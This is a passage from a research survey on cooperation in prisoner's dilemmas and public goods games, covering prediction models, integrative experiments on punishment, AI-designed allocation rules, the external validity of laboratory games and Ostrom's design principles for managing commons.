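The learning model and the best machine-learning method predict new sessions about equally well. The learning model does better when it has to extrapolate, which is what a designer usually needs, though its advantage over the best machine-learning method is not quite significant in either case. The best machine-learning method also differs from column to column. Gradient boosting, which combines many small decision trees, was the best of these methods for second halves but had an error of 21 points for a new range of margins, so someone choosing a method in advance could easily pick one that fails outside the training data.

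Extending the learning model to allow two types of player, or to let people learn how to respond in later rounds, made almost no difference to its prediction errors. Replacing the margin with SizeBAD made the predictions slightly worse, but the two measures are so closely related in the data that this is weak evidence against SizeBAD.

### Longer sessions and strategic uncertainty

Half the sessions had 21 supergames or fewer, too few to show where cooperation would settle. Fudenberg and Karreskog Rehbinder therefore simulated 10,000 supergames under the rules of Dal Bó and Fréchette's 2011 experiment, with 14 players in each group. They repeated each simulation 1,000 times. The last column gives the range containing the middle 90% of groups.

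| R | δ | Margin | Median cooperation | Middle 90% of groups |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 32 | 0.50 | −0.32 | 1% | 0% to 4% |
| 40 | 0.50 | −0.11 | 1% | 0% to 5% |
| 48 | 0.50 | 0.11 | 40% | 0% to 79% |
| 32 | 0.75 | −0.07 | 6% | 0% to 38% |
| 40 | 0.75 | 0.14 | 51% | 18% to 83% |
| 48 | 0.75 | 0.36 | 80% | 54% to 100% |

Cooperation usually dies out or stays low when the margin is negative, and it becomes common when the margin is large. In between, groups with identical rules and identical learners can end up with almost any level of cooperation. A whole group can learn to cooperate because of a few lucky early partnerships or some unusually long supergames.

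Larger groups reduce this variation but don't remove it. With R at 48 and δ at 0.5, the range is still 24%–60% among 1,000 players. It narrows to 44%–49% if every supergame also has exactly the expected length, so chance differences in length cause most of the remaining spread.

Real sessions vary in a similar way. Where the margin was between 0 and 0.15, average cooperation ranged from 15% to 70% across the middle 90% of sessions. An experimenter who ran two sessions under each set of rules could easily mistake such differences for the effect of a parameter. Similarly, a policy maker's pilot could fail in one village under rules that would work in another.

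First-round cooperation tended to rise with practice when the margin was above 0.15, fall when it was negative, and stay near 50% in between. According to the model, cooperation stays near 50% when the margin is small and positive because cooperative and uncooperative openings then earn about the same. This may explain why Dal Bó and Fréchette found that risk dominance alone does not make cooperation common.

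### Later tests on human data

Several other models predict human play well but were not tested on whether they can predict the effect of new rules. *Data-Driven Dynamic Decision Models* (2016) searched for a simple strategy that fits 108,305 decisions from repeated prisoner's dilemmas. The result, a mixture of tit-for-tat and grim trigger, correctly predicted 82% of another 27,083 decisions.

Two later papers used 8,257 nine-move sequences from the data that Nay and Vorobeychik had assembled. *Online Learning in Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma to Mimic Human Behavior* (2020) found that simple trial-and-error algorithms reproduced the decline in cooperation over the course of a game. *Predicting human decision making in psychological tasks with recurrent neural networks* (2020) reported that a small neural network predicted cooperation much better than the other methods tested. Both papers split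 the sequences at random, so the training data probably included other people playing the same games, which makes the test much easier than predicting play in a game structure left out of training.

Researchers have also tried using language models in place of participants. In *Large language models replicate and predict human cooperation across experiments*, Cera Palatsi, Martin-Gutierrez and colleagues (2025) gave three small open models 121 one-shot games that more than 500 visitors to a games festival in Barcelona had played. Only 25 of these games are prisoner's dilemmas. Averaged over all 121, people cooperated 48% of the time, compared with 40% for Llama, 57% for Qwen and 72% for Mistral. Llama reproduced the human pattern across payoffs most closely, but only when the researchers asked it to reason in steps and used another model to filter out illogical answers. When asked for a choice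 directly, it cooperated almost at random. The researchers have also registered predictions for games that nobody has played, which will be a better test.

*Modeling Human Behavior in the Prisoner's Dilemma with Large Language Models* (Gao and Raffo, 2026) describes a small experiment comparing five small open models with people who had played 100 rounds of the game. People cooperated 56% of the time with a fixed partner and 29% of the time when partners kept changing. No model's cooperation rate fell by more than five percentage points when partners changed, and two models cooperated more. A designer who relied on these models would have concluded that keeping the same partner hardly affects cooperation. Larger models may do better, but they would need the same test.

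Algorithms that learn only from their own payoffs can't replace human data either. In *Algorithmic Cooperation*, Kasberger, Martin and colleagues (2026) found that such algorithms cooperated less than people in repeated prisoner's dilemmas, especially where cooperation was risky or was not an equilibrium. A designer who relied on them would therefore misjudge the gain from making cooperation safer.

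Data from a wider variety of games would improve the rankings more than a better algorithm would. *Capturing the Complexity of Human Strategic Decision-Making with Machine Learning* (2024) shows what is feasible for games played once, with more than 90,000 decisions by 4,900 people in over 2,400 computer-generated two-player games. That is about half as many decisions as Nay and Vorobeychik had, but 80 times as many games. Having that many games let the researchers use machine learning to find patterns that existing theories had missed, then build a simple model that predicted almost as well as the machine-learning model.

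## Experiments that vary many parameters at once

If one laboratory finds that punishment benefits a group and another finds that it doesn't, the results could differ because of group size, game length, the cost of imposing a fine or something neither laboratory reported. In 1973 the psychologist Allen Newell compared this way of doing research to playing twenty questions with nature. He doubted that the answers would fit together, even after another 300 good papers.

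In *Beyond playing 20 questions with nature*, Almaatouq, Griffiths and colleagues (2024) think little has changed. Social theories are seldom precise enough to show which features of an experiment can be ignored, so researchers set many features arbitrarily. A meta-analysis can't make the results comparable. Almaatouq and colleagues propose integrative experiments instead. Researchers list the features that might matter and give each a range, so that every possible experiment is a point in a "design space". They then run experiments at points spread across that space, fit a model to the results and test whether it predicts the results at new points.

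### Punishment in 360 conditions

*Integrative experiments identify how punishment affects welfare in public goods games* (Alsobay, Rand and colleagues, 2026) used this approach to study when groups benefit from letting members pay to punish one another. The final version, published in *Science*, has the same main results as the 2025 preprint.

One study used pairs of public goods games. The two games in a pair had the same rules, except that players could punish in only one of them. In all, 7,100 people made 147,618 decisions under 360 conditions.

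The first, "learning" wave covered 320 conditions, usually with one group each. A single group provides little information about its condition, but on a fixed budget, testing many conditions once shows more about interactions than testing a few conditions many times. The researchers chose the conditions with a Sobol sequence, so coverage was still even when the money ran out early. For the "validation" wave, they drew 20 new pairs of games at random and ran each game with 8 to 12 groups.

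| | Learning wave | Validation wave |
|---|---|---|
| Participants | 3,618 | 3,482 |
| Groups | 335 | 417 |
| Contributions, without and with punishment | 73%, 80% | 74%, 82% |
| Normalized efficiency, without and with punishment | 0.71, 0.63 | 0.72, 0.68 |
| Setting where punishment did most harm | 0.78, 0.44 | 0.72, 0.40 |
| Setting where punishment did most good | 0.56, 0.80 | 0.63, 0.81 |

In the validation wave, punishment again raised contributions, but the fall in average efficiency was small enough to be due to chance. Across the learning and validation waves, the effect on efficiency ranged from a 44% loss to a 43% gain. The 43% gain comes from the learning wave, where the researchers had to combine similar conditions into 20 clusters to get usable averages. The largest gain in the validation wave was 29%.

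These extremes are probably exaggerated, because the highest and lowest of 20 noisy estimates are usually partly due to luck. The cluster with the 44% loss contained only 13 groups, and its estimated effect was 1.5 times its standard error. In the validation wave, Alsobay and colleagues attribute 37% of the variation between estimates to real differences between settings, which by a rough calculation means that the true effects are spread only about 60% as widely as the estimates. Still, a test on both waves together indicates that the effect of punishment probably differs between settings.

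Punishment lowered efficiency in 15 of the 20 learning clusters, so a designer who knew nothing else about a group would do better not to introduce it.

### Predicting what punishment will do

A water committee deciding whether to let households fine one another knows its own rules and how well the system works now, but not how well it would work with fines. Alsobay and colleagues gave their models the same kind of information, namely a game's parameters and the efficiency that groups reached without punishment. They trained the models on 150 pairs of games from the first wave, then used them to predict efficiency with punishment in the 20 validation settings.

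The most accurate model was an elastic net, a linear regression that shrinks its coefficients towards zero to avoid fitting noise. It included an interaction between every pair of inputs. The researchers also asked 53 academics and 500 laypeople to make the same predictions. The table gives typical errors in percentage points of efficiency.

| Prediction | Typical error |
|---|---|
| Elastic net | 4.5 |
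| Ordinary regression | 5.2 |
| Random forest | 5.4 |
| Average of the laypeople's forecasts | 6.4 |
| Average of the experts' forecasts | 6.5 |
| The same efficiency in every setting | 6.6 |
| The average effect of punishment in every setting | 6.8 |
| No effect of punishment | 7.1 |

The elastic net explains 53% of the variance in efficiency under punishment, relative to predicting the same efficiency everywhere. The laypeople's average prediction explains 5% and the experts' average prediction 2%. The elastic net also predicts how much punishment changes efficiency, with a squared error 56% lower than that from assuming the average effect everywhere.

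The model's lead over the experts is uncertain because there were only 20 settings to predict. The 95% confidence interval for the difference in typical error runs from −0.1 to 3.7 points, so the model could be far better than the experts or no better. The elastic net was also the best of five models on the validation data, but it came third on the learning data. A researcher choosing by the learning data alone would have picked a neural network, which had an error of 5.8 points on the validation data.

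None of the 553 individual forecasters beat the elastic net, though the best layperson came very close. The experts were unpaid, only six came from the researchers' list of people who had published public goods papers, and their median prediction took 29 seconds. More careful experts might do better. Still, the committee has little reason to trust anyone's quick judgement about whether fines would help.

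### Which features predict success

Alsobay and colleagues ranked the features by shuffling each one across the validation settings. The table gives the results for the elastic net.

| Feature | Increase in error when shuffled | Predicted influence on efficiency with punishment |
|---|---|---|
| Communication | 60% | Raises it |
| Coins start in the common fund (opt-out) | 18% | Raises it if players can contribute any amount, lowers it if they must give all or nothing |
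| All-or-nothing contributions | Between 11.5% and 18% | Depends on other features |
| Game length | 11.5% | Raises it only if players can communicate |
| Visible earnings | Between 4.6% and 11.5% | Depends on other features |
| Rewards available | 4.6% | Raises it |
| Impact of punishment relative to its cost | About zero | No clear influence |

Communication ranked first in all five models, but the order of the other features varied, so the 18% for the contribution default is much less certain than the 60% for communication. The error bars in this analysis show only how much the result changes between random shuffles, not how much it would change with 20 different settings.

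The interaction between communication and game length matters most for a designer. In earlier experiments, punishment led to better payoffs in longer games. In the fitted model, this holds only when players can talk, so an experimenter who studied only silent groups would conclude that length hardly matters. Alsobay and colleagues suggest, but did not test, that groups use conversation to agree on what each member should contribute and whom to punish, which would prevent arbitrary or retaliatory fines.

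The benefit of longer games is also smaller when players can see each other's earnings. Players who see that free riders earn more may lose interest in enforcing the rules, or players who were punished may find it easier to identify their punishers and retaliate.

The result for defaults is harder to explain because the money at stake in an opt-out game, where players can withdraw their coins from the common fund, is the same as in an ordinary game. For the water committee, an opt-out default would put every household on the work rota unless it took its name off. According to the model, fines would then work better if households could withdraw some of their hours, but worse if they had to do all the work or none. Visible earnings make the opt-out default less helpful in either case.

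The regression estimated around 80 interactions from 150 pairs of games. Alsobay and colleagues registered the validation settings before running them, but they describe the ranking and the interactions as exploratory. Other evidence suggests caution about defaults. *From self-interest to collective action* (Montero-Porras, Suchon and colleagues, 2025) tested defaults in a game where people take from a shared resource. A default of restraint reduced extraction only temporarily, and its effect faded faster than that of an exploitative default.

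The most surprising result is the low rank of punishment technology, the amount a target loses for each coin the punisher spends. It may matter less than the setting in which people punish, or the model may have learned misleading patterns about it from the first wave. Raising this amount also makes deterrence cheaper but misuse costlier, and these effects may roughly cancel out over the tested range of one to four coins.

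### What the ranking measures

This ranking shows which features help predict efficiency under punishment when efficiency without punishment is already known. It doesn't rank the causes of cooperation in general. The marginal per capita return (MPCR), for example, could strongly affect efficiency without punishment and still add little to the prediction, because that efficiency is already an input to the model.

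Part of communication's lead may come from noise in the training data. Suppose communication raises efficiency by ten points whether or not players can punish, and so doesn't change the effect of punishment. A model given the true average efficiency without punishment would give communication no extra weight. In the learning wave, however, the model usually had data from only one such group for each setting, and that group might have done well or badly by luck. If luck accounts for half of the variation among otherwise similar settings, a regression gives that group's result only half weight and attributes the other five points to communication. These numbers are invented, but any noisy baseline would produce the same kind of bias.

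The outcome also differs, because the models predict ordinary efficiency, while the average effects use normalized efficiency. One coin lost to punishment is 2.5% of what a fully cooperative player earns in a round when the multiplier is 2, but 0.5% when it is 10. The same fines therefore reduce measured efficiency by less when the return on contributions is higher, which may partly explain why the model predicts that a higher MPCR helps.

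### Ranges and participants

Communication was either on or off, so the experiment captured the full effect of adding a chat window. Other features had narrower ranges. For example, games lasted at most 30 rounds, while some earlier punishment experiments ran for 50. About half the games allowed communication, so its high rank wouldn't carry over to a set of villages that all hold regular meetings.

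The design space described by Almaatouq and colleagues includes the characteristics of participants, but this experiment didn't vary them. Everyone came from the online platforms Amazon Mechanical Turk or Prolific, and the Prolific workers lived in the United States, Britain or Canada. The 20 coins in each round were worth about seven cents. These groups already contributed most of their coins without punishment, which left little room for improvement. Fines might help more in a village where few people cooperate without them, although earlier studies have found that punishment works much better in some societies than in others.

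The 15 members of one group unexpectedly used the chat window to organise a ring in which they spent all their coins on rewarding one another. Because the rewards were worth more than they cost, the group earned 27 times what full cooperation would have paid. Alsobay and colleagues excluded the group as an outlier, which makes sense for estimating averages, but a committee that subsidised rewards would need to know that people can use them this way.

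In MIT Sloan's *Integrative experiment design reveals hidden patterns in decades-old social science research* (2026), the researchers say their findings are not direct prescriptions for policy. Almaatouq recommends that policy makers run an integrative experiment in their own setting. An irrigation agency with hundreds of villages might be able to do this, but a single village could not.

A commentary by Musslick and others objects that a large investment in one design space could discourage researchers from looking for better ones. In many areas, they are still working out which kinds of experiment capture what they want to study. The risk seems modest for punishment, since the public goods game has been in use for decades. It would be more serious for a question that none of the 14 parameters describes, such as how officials abuse the power to fine.

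### Letting a computer search for the rule

A designer may not need a ranking if a computer can search for a good rule directly. Researchers at Google DeepMind have done this with reinforcement learning, in which a program tries many actions and gradually favours those that score well. *Human-centred mechanism design with Democratic AI* (Koster, Balaguer and colleagues, 2022) used it to decide how a group should divide its common fund.

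Their game had four players and a multiplier of 1.6. One player received ten coins a round and the other three received between two and ten each, depending on the condition. The table shows what players would earn under three standard rules for dividing the fund in the most unequal condition, where the other three receive two coins each. It assumes that everyone else contributes all their coins.

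| The fund is divided | Rich player gives all | Rich player gives nothing | Poor player gives all | Poor player gives nothing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equally | 6.4 | 12.4 | 6.4 | 7.6 |
| By coins contributed | 16 | 10 | 3.2 | 2 |
| By share of own endowment contributed | 6.4 | 10 | 6.4 | 2 |

Real players largely followed these incentives. Contributions fell over ten rounds under equal division and rose when each player's return depended on the coins they gave. Under the third rule, poorer players soon learned to contribute but richer ones did not, which left less money in the fund for everyone.

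To find a better rule, the researchers first trained neural networks on earlier games to imitate human players. They then trained another network to divide the fund in whatever way won the most votes from these simulated players. Finally, new groups of people played ten rounds under the learned rule and ten under a rival rule, then voted on which to use in further paid rounds.

| Rival | Votes for the learned rule |
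|---|---|
| Equal division | 66% |
| Division by coins contributed | 61% |
| Division by share of endowment contributed | 54.5% |
| A rule trained on purely self-interested simulated players | 57% |
| Human referees, trained and paid by the vote | 62% |

The learned rule mostly paid people according to the share of their endowment they contributed, but it returned almost nothing to anyone who gave less than about half. In the most unequal condition, it did no better than the standard rule it resembles.

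The comparison with self-interested simulated players shows why the model of behaviour matters. The rule trained on those simulated players gave most of the fund to the three poorer players when endowments were unequal. When real people played under this rule, the rich player soon stopped contributing and the whole group earned less. With equal endowments, the two learned rules did equally well.

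A rule that wins votes may not maximise cooperation or earnings. Koster and colleagues acknowledge that a majority could vote for a rule that exploits a minority, and they suggest building protections for minorities into the program's goal.

### Sharing a pool that can run dry

A later experiment is closer to a shared water supply. In *Deep reinforcement learning can promote sustainable human behaviour* (Koster, Pîslar and colleagues, 2025), a "manager" had a pool of up to 200 units to divide among four players each round. Players could keep their units or return them, and returned units grew by 40%. If the manager hands out a full pool, players must return 71% of it to refill it, which leaves them 57 units to keep. This time the program's goal was to maximise the total that players kept over the game.

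The first test involved 160 groups playing 40 rounds each. When the manager divided the pool equally, free riding usually emptied it, and all four players were still active at the end in only 5% of games. A manager who allocated units in proportion to what each player had last returned kept 60% of games going, but never with all four players. A player who returned nothing in one round received nothing in the next, and so could never return anything again.

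The learned rule kept 65% of games going, and in more than half of those all four players were still active. It produced about 150% more for the players than proportional allocation did, and they shared it more equally. It typically cut off people who returned nothing for one to five rounds and then made them a generous offer. It also divided the pool more equally when the pool was full.

The researchers used these observations to write a simpler rule. The manager divides a fraction (R/200)^22 of the pool equally, where R is the number of units in the pool, and allocates the rest in proportion to what each player last returned. The manager therefore divides the whole pool equally when it holds 200 units, about a third of it at 190, about a tenth at 180, and almost none at 150.

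In a second experiment, players earned about as much under the simple rule as under the learned one, and their earnings were more equal. Players later earned somewhat more under a retrained network than under the simple rule, but their earnings were again less equal. They judged the simple rule fairer and easier to understand, and preferred to play under it again. However, they had read an explanation of how the simple rule worked but were told only that the network aimed to make them as much money as possible, which may have influenced their ratings. Even so, a water committee might accept slightly lower earnings for a rule it can explain to every household.

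The retrained network's advantage grew as players gained experience. When groups played three games in a row, earnings rose from the first game to the third under the network and fell under proportional allocation.

Both studies depend on simulated players who behave like real ones. In the pool game they did, and they correctly predicted how people would respond to the simple rule, which was not in their training data. Many other searches have been run only in simulation. *Deep mechanism design* (Tacchetti, Koster and colleagues, 2025) reviews one in which a program could reward or fine artificial players in a repeated prisoner's dilemma. The program first rewarded cooperation, then switched to fining defectors once cooperation had spread and the rewards had become expensive. Real people might react differently to the switch.

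A search of this kind also finds a rule for only one game. The pool experiments always had four players who couldn't talk to each other, and returned units always grew by 40%. The results don't show how the best rule would change for twelve households that meet every month.

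## Whether laboratory cooperation predicts behaviour outside

If a water committee wants to know which households will do their share of canal repairs, people's choices in a laboratory game have to predict what the same people do at the canal. If it wants to know whether fines would help, only the direction of their effect has to be the same in the laboratory and at the canal. To choose between fines and meetings, the committee needs to know how large both effects would be at the canal, or at least which would be larger.

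A result can carry over in one of these respects and not in another. Suppose that talking raises every player's contribution by four coins, and a meeting raises every household's work on the canal by four hours. The effect of talking has carried over, even if the most generous players work no harder on the canal than anyone else. In another village, the generous players might all work hard on the canal, but meetings might not increase anyone's work.

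### Reasons for doubt

Levitt and List (2007), in *What Do Laboratory Experiments Measuring Social Preferences Reveal about the Real World?*, argue that laboratory games often exaggerate people's willingness to give up money for others. They write the value of an action a as

U = M(a, v, n, s) + W(a, v).

W is the effect on the person's wealth, which depends on the stakes v. M is the moral cost or benefit, which depends on v, social norms n, and scrutiny s (how closely others are watching). In a typical experiment the stakes are small and the experimenter records every choice, so M should count for more than it does in an anonymous market.

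Some of the cited evidence comes from the dictator game, which measures how much people give away. Under the usual conditions, 22 of 48 people gave at least $3 out of $10. Only 12 of 77 did so when the experimenter couldn't tell who had given what, though other researchers' data cast doubt on this result. In another experiment, raising the sum from $10 to $100 cut the median share given from 40% to 20%. In a third experiment, raising it from $10 to $40 made no perceptible difference.

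List also compared how sports-card traders behaved in a laboratory and at a card show. In the laboratory, they gave better cards to buyers who offered more money. At the show, where they didn't know they were in an experiment, price and quality were hardly related unless buyers could have the card graded and might come back. This is evidence against relying on the traders' generosity, but it supports repeated-game theory's implications for institutions, because the traders responded to the prospect of future business and to what buyers could find out.

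Laboratory results also call for caution because people who agree to take part may differ from those who refuse. Traders who refused to take part in the laboratory session were less generous at the show than those who agreed, although the difference was not statistically significant. Another reason for caution is that people bring habits from their own lives into the game. The Orma, one of 15 small-scale societies that Joseph Henrich and colleagues studied, recognised the public goods game as similar to the *harambee*, a collection for a local school or road, and gave generously.

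Levitt and List accept that laboratory games can also understate how much people cooperate outside. Laboratory players are usually strangers who can hardly communicate, while villagers may work in front of people they have known all their lives.

Most of these objections concern how much people cooperate, not how much a rule changes their cooperation. If being watched adds ten points to cooperation both with and without fines, the experimenter still measures the effect of fines correctly. The estimate is wrong only if being watched changes the effect of the rule. For example, players who know an experimenter is watching may respond less to being watched by other players, so laboratory experiments could underestimate the effect of a sign-up sheet in a lobby.

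### The reply

Falk and Heckman (2009), in *Lab Experiments Are a Major Source of Knowledge in the Social Sciences*, reject realism as the test of good evidence. They write an outcome Y, such as cooperation, as a function of all its causes:

Y = f(X₁, X₂, …, X_N).

The effect of X₁ is the change in Y when X₁ changes and the other causes stay fixed. In general this effect depends on the values of the other causes. It is independent of them only if

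Y = φ(X₁) + g(X₂, …, X_N),

and even then its size depends on where X₁ starts and how far it moves, unless φ is a straight line. An experiment with students gives the effect at one set of values, and a card show gives it at another. Neither directly gives the effect in a village, so the card show is not a better guide just because it is a real market.

They also argue that experimenters can test most of the objections in the laboratory by varying the stakes, the degree of anonymity or the participants. In one such experiment, workers still rewarded generous employers with greater effort when the payments equalled three months' income.

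The two sides agree on more than their titles suggest. Levitt and List say that their warning applies equally to field data, and that applying any result to a new setting requires a theory. The two sides differ mainly on whether laboratory experiments predictably overstate generosity. The equation is probably more useful to a designer than a general verdict on laboratories, because it shows the need to look for causes that change a rule's effect and differ between the experiment and the village.

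### Comparing the same people in games and outside

Galizzi and Navarro-Martinez (2015), in *On the External Validity of Social-Preference Games*, recruited 363 people in London for three sessions. In the first, participants reported how often they had helped others. In the second, they played seven games, including a four-person public goods game. After the third, each participant left with £30 in notes and coins and met a research assistant outside. The assistant asked for help with some boxes, the use of a phone, or a donation to a children's charity, an environmental charity or the laboratory's own research.

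LSE's *Learning about pro social behaviours out of the lab* reports that people's decisions in games barely predicted their behaviour in the field. Only one of the 40 correlations between the two was statistically significant, and none remained so after correction for the number of tests. People were fairly consistent from game to game, with two thirds of the correlations between their decisions in different games significant.

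Each situation had only 44 to 73 participants, so a weak correlation would usually not have been significant. Still, a rough calculation suggests that five or six of the 40 correlations would have been significant if their true values had all been 0.14. The true correlations were therefore probably weaker than that on average, at least for these situations. One situation was also a poor test because 88% of people helped with the boxes, which left little variation to predict.

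A meta-analysis that Galizzi and Navarro-Martinez added to the final version of their paper found an average correlation of 0.14 between behaviour in laboratory games and behaviour outside in earlier research. *Bridging the gap between the economics lab and the field* (Wang and Navarro-Martinez, 2023) summarises the meta-analysis and reports that 39.7% of the correlations were significant. If both measures follow bell curves, a correlation of 0.14 means that someone who is more generous than the median player in a game will be more generous than the median person outside about 54% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. Selective publication may have inflated the average correlation.

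Carrying a box for a stranger is very different from sharing a water supply. Navarro-Martinez and Pirla (2025), in *Searching for the external validity of social preference games*, point out that economists have no agreed list of settings that each game should predict. Researchers can therefore dismiss a missing correlation as irrelevant, or invent a reason for one they find. To draw up such a list, Navarro-Martinez and Pirla reviewed published papers and surveyed experimental economists. In leading economics journals, nine papers using public goods games named a real setting where the results might apply. Three mentioned the design of pay or sanctions and three mentioned teams, but only one mentioned environmental policy. The list records what researchers expect the games to predict, and those expectations still need testing.

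### Measurement error or context

Weak correlations can arise even when a game measures a real trait, because one choice in a game and one act outside both depend partly on mood and chance. The standard formula is

observed correlation = true correlation × √(reliability of the game × reliability of the field measure).

Reliability is the share of the variation in a measure that reflects lasting differences between people. Suppose it is 0.5 for one play of a game and 0.2 for a single day's behaviour, and the true correlation between the two is 0.45. The observed correlation is then 0.14. Averaging seven plays of the game and 14 days of behaviour raises the reliabilities to about 0.88 and 0.78, and the observed correlation to 0.37. The initial reliabilities and the true correlation are invented, but the numbers of plays and days come from a real experiment.

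In *Increasing the external validity of social preference games by reducing measurement error*, Wang and Navarro-Martinez (2023) had people play three games on seven occasions and tracked their helpful acts for 14 days. Choices in the games predicted single acts poorly, but the predictions became much better as the researchers combined more acts and more rounds. In *Do multiple-trial games better reflect prosocial behavior than single-trial games?*, Haesevoets, Van Hiel and colleagues (2020) similarly combined choices from prisoner's dilemmas and other social dilemmas with varied payoffs, and compared them with people's own reports of donations, commuting and environmental behaviour.

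This affects how a committee should interpret the weak correlations, because the committee cares about a household's work over a whole season rather than on one morning. A single game would still be a poor way to choose a warden.

Noise is only part of the explanation. In their other experiment, Wang and Navarro-Martinez gradually made a dictator game more like a real request for charity. In the standard version, students divided €5 with another student. In the final version, they earned the money by typing sequences of symbols, then met a collector with a bucket at the laboratory door. A few days later, a different collector approached the students in a university square. The correlation between giving in the game and giving in the square was 0.21 for the standard version and 0.65 for the final one, and most of the increase came from having students earn the money.

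By the formula above, a correlation of 0.65 is possible only if the reliability of the donation in the square is at least 0.42. Correcting for noise in the donation would therefore raise the standard game's correlation from 0.21 to about 0.32 at most. The remaining gap must come from noise in the game or from its different context. Making the game more realistic did not improve predictions of whether the students later looked for volunteering opportunities. To predict work on a canal, an experimenter should therefore probably build a game about that work.

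### Fishers and forest users

There is better evidence that laboratory cooperation predicts behaviour outside when people's daily conduct is itself a social dilemma. In *A field study on cooperativeness and impatience*, Fehr and Leibbrandt (2011) studied Brazilian fishers who depended on open fishing grounds for most or all of their income. Anyone who catches too much leaves fewer fish for others now and for everyone later. Fishers who cooperated more in a public goods experiment exploited the grounds less, as did those who were more patient in a separate test. Cavalcanti and Leibbrandt (2017) found that fishers who contributed more in a game were also, by their own account, more likely to denounce free riders.

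*Conditional Cooperation and Costly Monitoring Explain Success in Forest Commons Management* (Rustagi, Engel and Kosfeld, 2010) compares 49 groups of forest users in Ethiopia. The researchers used an experiment to identify conditional cooperators, who contribute more when others do. Groups with a larger share of conditional cooperators managed their forests more successfully. Surveys suggested that this was because conditional cooperators used monitoring to enforce cooperation, even though it took up their own time.

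Group averages probably make such links easier to detect, because chance differences between members partly cancel out. But the researchers did not assign people to groups at random. Cooperative people may protect forests, and growing up with a well-run forest may also teach people to cooperate.

*The interdependence of rules and cooperative values in commons management* examines when rules work. If users enforce the rules themselves, patrolling becomes a second dilemma, because everyone would prefer somebody else to do it. Members of groups that had both rules and cooperators spent much more time monitoring, were more optimistic about others' contributions and contributed more themselves. The analysis accounts for groups not forming at random. The results suggest an interaction between rules and cooperators that laboratory experiments can easily miss, because the software in most punishment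 experiments shows everyone's contribution without anyone having to monitor.

### When an effect disappears

Sometimes even the direction of an effect differs outside the laboratory. Stoop, Noussair and van Soest (2010), in *From the lab to the field*, set up a dilemma among recreational anglers at a private fishing facility, in which groups earned more if their members caught fewer fish. The anglers did not cooperate at all.

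Further treatments traced the difference to the activity itself, ruling out the participants and the absence of a laboratory as explanations. Anglers would not reduce their fishing effort, whether the reward for the group was money or more chances to fish. Presumably they had come to fish and enjoyed it, so holding back meant giving up more than the experimenters' payoffs included, and the real T in the prisoner's dilemma was higher than the stated one.

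In *Punishment, Reward, and Cooperation in a Framed Field Experiment*, the same researchers (Noussair, van Soest and Stoop, 2011) tested sanctions in a field dilemma. They report that people mostly punished those who failed to cooperate and that the more cooperative members gave the rewards, as usually happens in the laboratory. But neither punishment nor reward increased cooperation. A committee should therefore check that fines change what people do, not only that they fall on the right people.

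### Differences between societies

Henrich and colleagues found wide variation between their 15 small-scale societies, even with nearly the same payoffs and procedures everywhere. But Spadaro, Graf and colleagues (2022), in *Cross-Cultural Variation in Cooperation*, analysed 1,506 studies of social dilemmas in 70 societies and found very little difference between societies in how much strangers cooperate, after controlling for ten features of the studies. Trust, religion and the rule of law did not explain the remaining differences. The results were similar for 41 American states.

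Both findings may be right. Henrich and colleagues chose societies with very different ways of life, including foragers and whale hunters. Experimenters in modern societies often recruit students, and students from different countries may be more alike than the general populations of those countries.

The design of an experiment seems to affect average cooperation among strangers more than the country where it is run, but Jin and colleagues' regression left most of the variation unexplained. Design can also change how game parameters rank. For example, temptation affected cooperation among people who played eight one-shot games but had almost no effect among those who played only one.

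A rule such as a fine can have very different effects in societies with similar average cooperation. In *Antisocial Punishment Across Societies* (2008), Benedikt Herrmann, Christian Thöni and Simon Gächter had students in 16 cities play the same four-person public goods game, with 20 coins each and an MPCR of 0.4. When players could punish one another, average contributions ranged from about 6 coins in Athens to 18 in Boston, a wider range than without punishment. In some cities, players often punished people who had contributed more than they had, which gave generous members a reason to give less.

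### Why a ranking may not transfer

The ranking of two effects is less likely to carry over from the laboratory than the direction of either one when the difference between them is small, as it often is, because a small difference can easily change sign. If effects are normally distributed across settings, Jin and colleagues' prediction intervals imply that punishment and communication would each help in roughly four new settings out of five. Punishment ranks first on average, but it would have the larger effect in only about 56% of new settings, assuming that the two effects vary independently. These intervals describe experiments, so effects may vary even more across real villages.

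The order of importance can change outside the laboratory because the feasible ranges differ, which can affect the order in any sensitivity analysis. It can also change because the experiment left out something that matters in the village, or because the rules interact with different local conditions. The invented example below combines the last two reasons. Meetings add 30 points to cooperation among people who don't already talk, and fines add 20 points when somebody is monitoring.

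| | Laboratory | Village |
|---|---|---|
| Share of people who already talk | 0% | 80% |
| Share of the time that somebody monitors | 100% | 60% |
| Effect of introducing meetings | 30 points | 6 points |
| Effect of introducing fines | 20 points | 12 points |

Both rules help in the laboratory and in the village, but the one that helps more in the laboratory helps less in the village. The experimenter could therefore have measured both effects perfectly and still have given the village the wrong advice. Varying communication in the laboratory would reveal part of the problem, but not the need for patrols, because the laboratory software does the monitoring. The committee could find out more easily than the experimenter how often its households already talk and who would be willing to walk the canal at night.

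## Programmes that change the rules of real shared resources

The political scientist Elinor Ostrom studied fisheries, forests, pastures and irrigation systems, some of which their users had managed for centuries, and asked what the successful ones had in common. Their specific rules differed too much to give a recipe, so in *Governing the Commons* (1990) she proposed eight more general "design principles". Successful groups have

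1. clear boundaries around the resource and the people who may use it
2. rules that suit local conditions and match what users take to what they put in
3. a say for most users in changing the rules
4. monitors who answer to the users
5. sanctions that start small and grow with the seriousness of the offence
6. cheap ways to settle disputes
7. a government that accepts their right to organise
8. in larger systems, several layers of organisation.

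*A Review of Design Principles for Community-based Natural Resource Management* (Cox, Arnold and Villamayor Tomás, 2010) examined 91 later studies. It split the principles into 11 conditions and coded 77 cases from the studies, recording which conditions each community met and whether it managed its resource successfully. The table uses the review's counts for seven of the conditions.

| Condition | Successes among cases that met it | Successes among cases that did not |
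|---|---|---|
| Benefits in proportion to contributions | 11 of 12 | 1 of 10 |
| Monitors accountable to the users | 27 of 28 | 2 of 10 |
| Clear boundaries around the users | 31 of 39 | 2 of 24 |
| Monitors present | 32 of 42 | 3 of 21 |
| Users help to change the rules | 20 of 27 | 6 of 22 |
| Graduated sanctions | 13 of 20 | 4 of 16 |
| Several layers of organisation | 27 of 40 | 4 of 11 |

The order of the top two conditions depends on the measure. Proportional benefits have the larger difference in success rates, at 82 percentage points against 76 for accountable monitors. Cox and colleagues instead compare the number of cases that fit a principle with the number that don't, which puts accountable monitors first (35 to 3, against 20 to 2). Each row also covers a different set of cases, because few case studies report on every condition.

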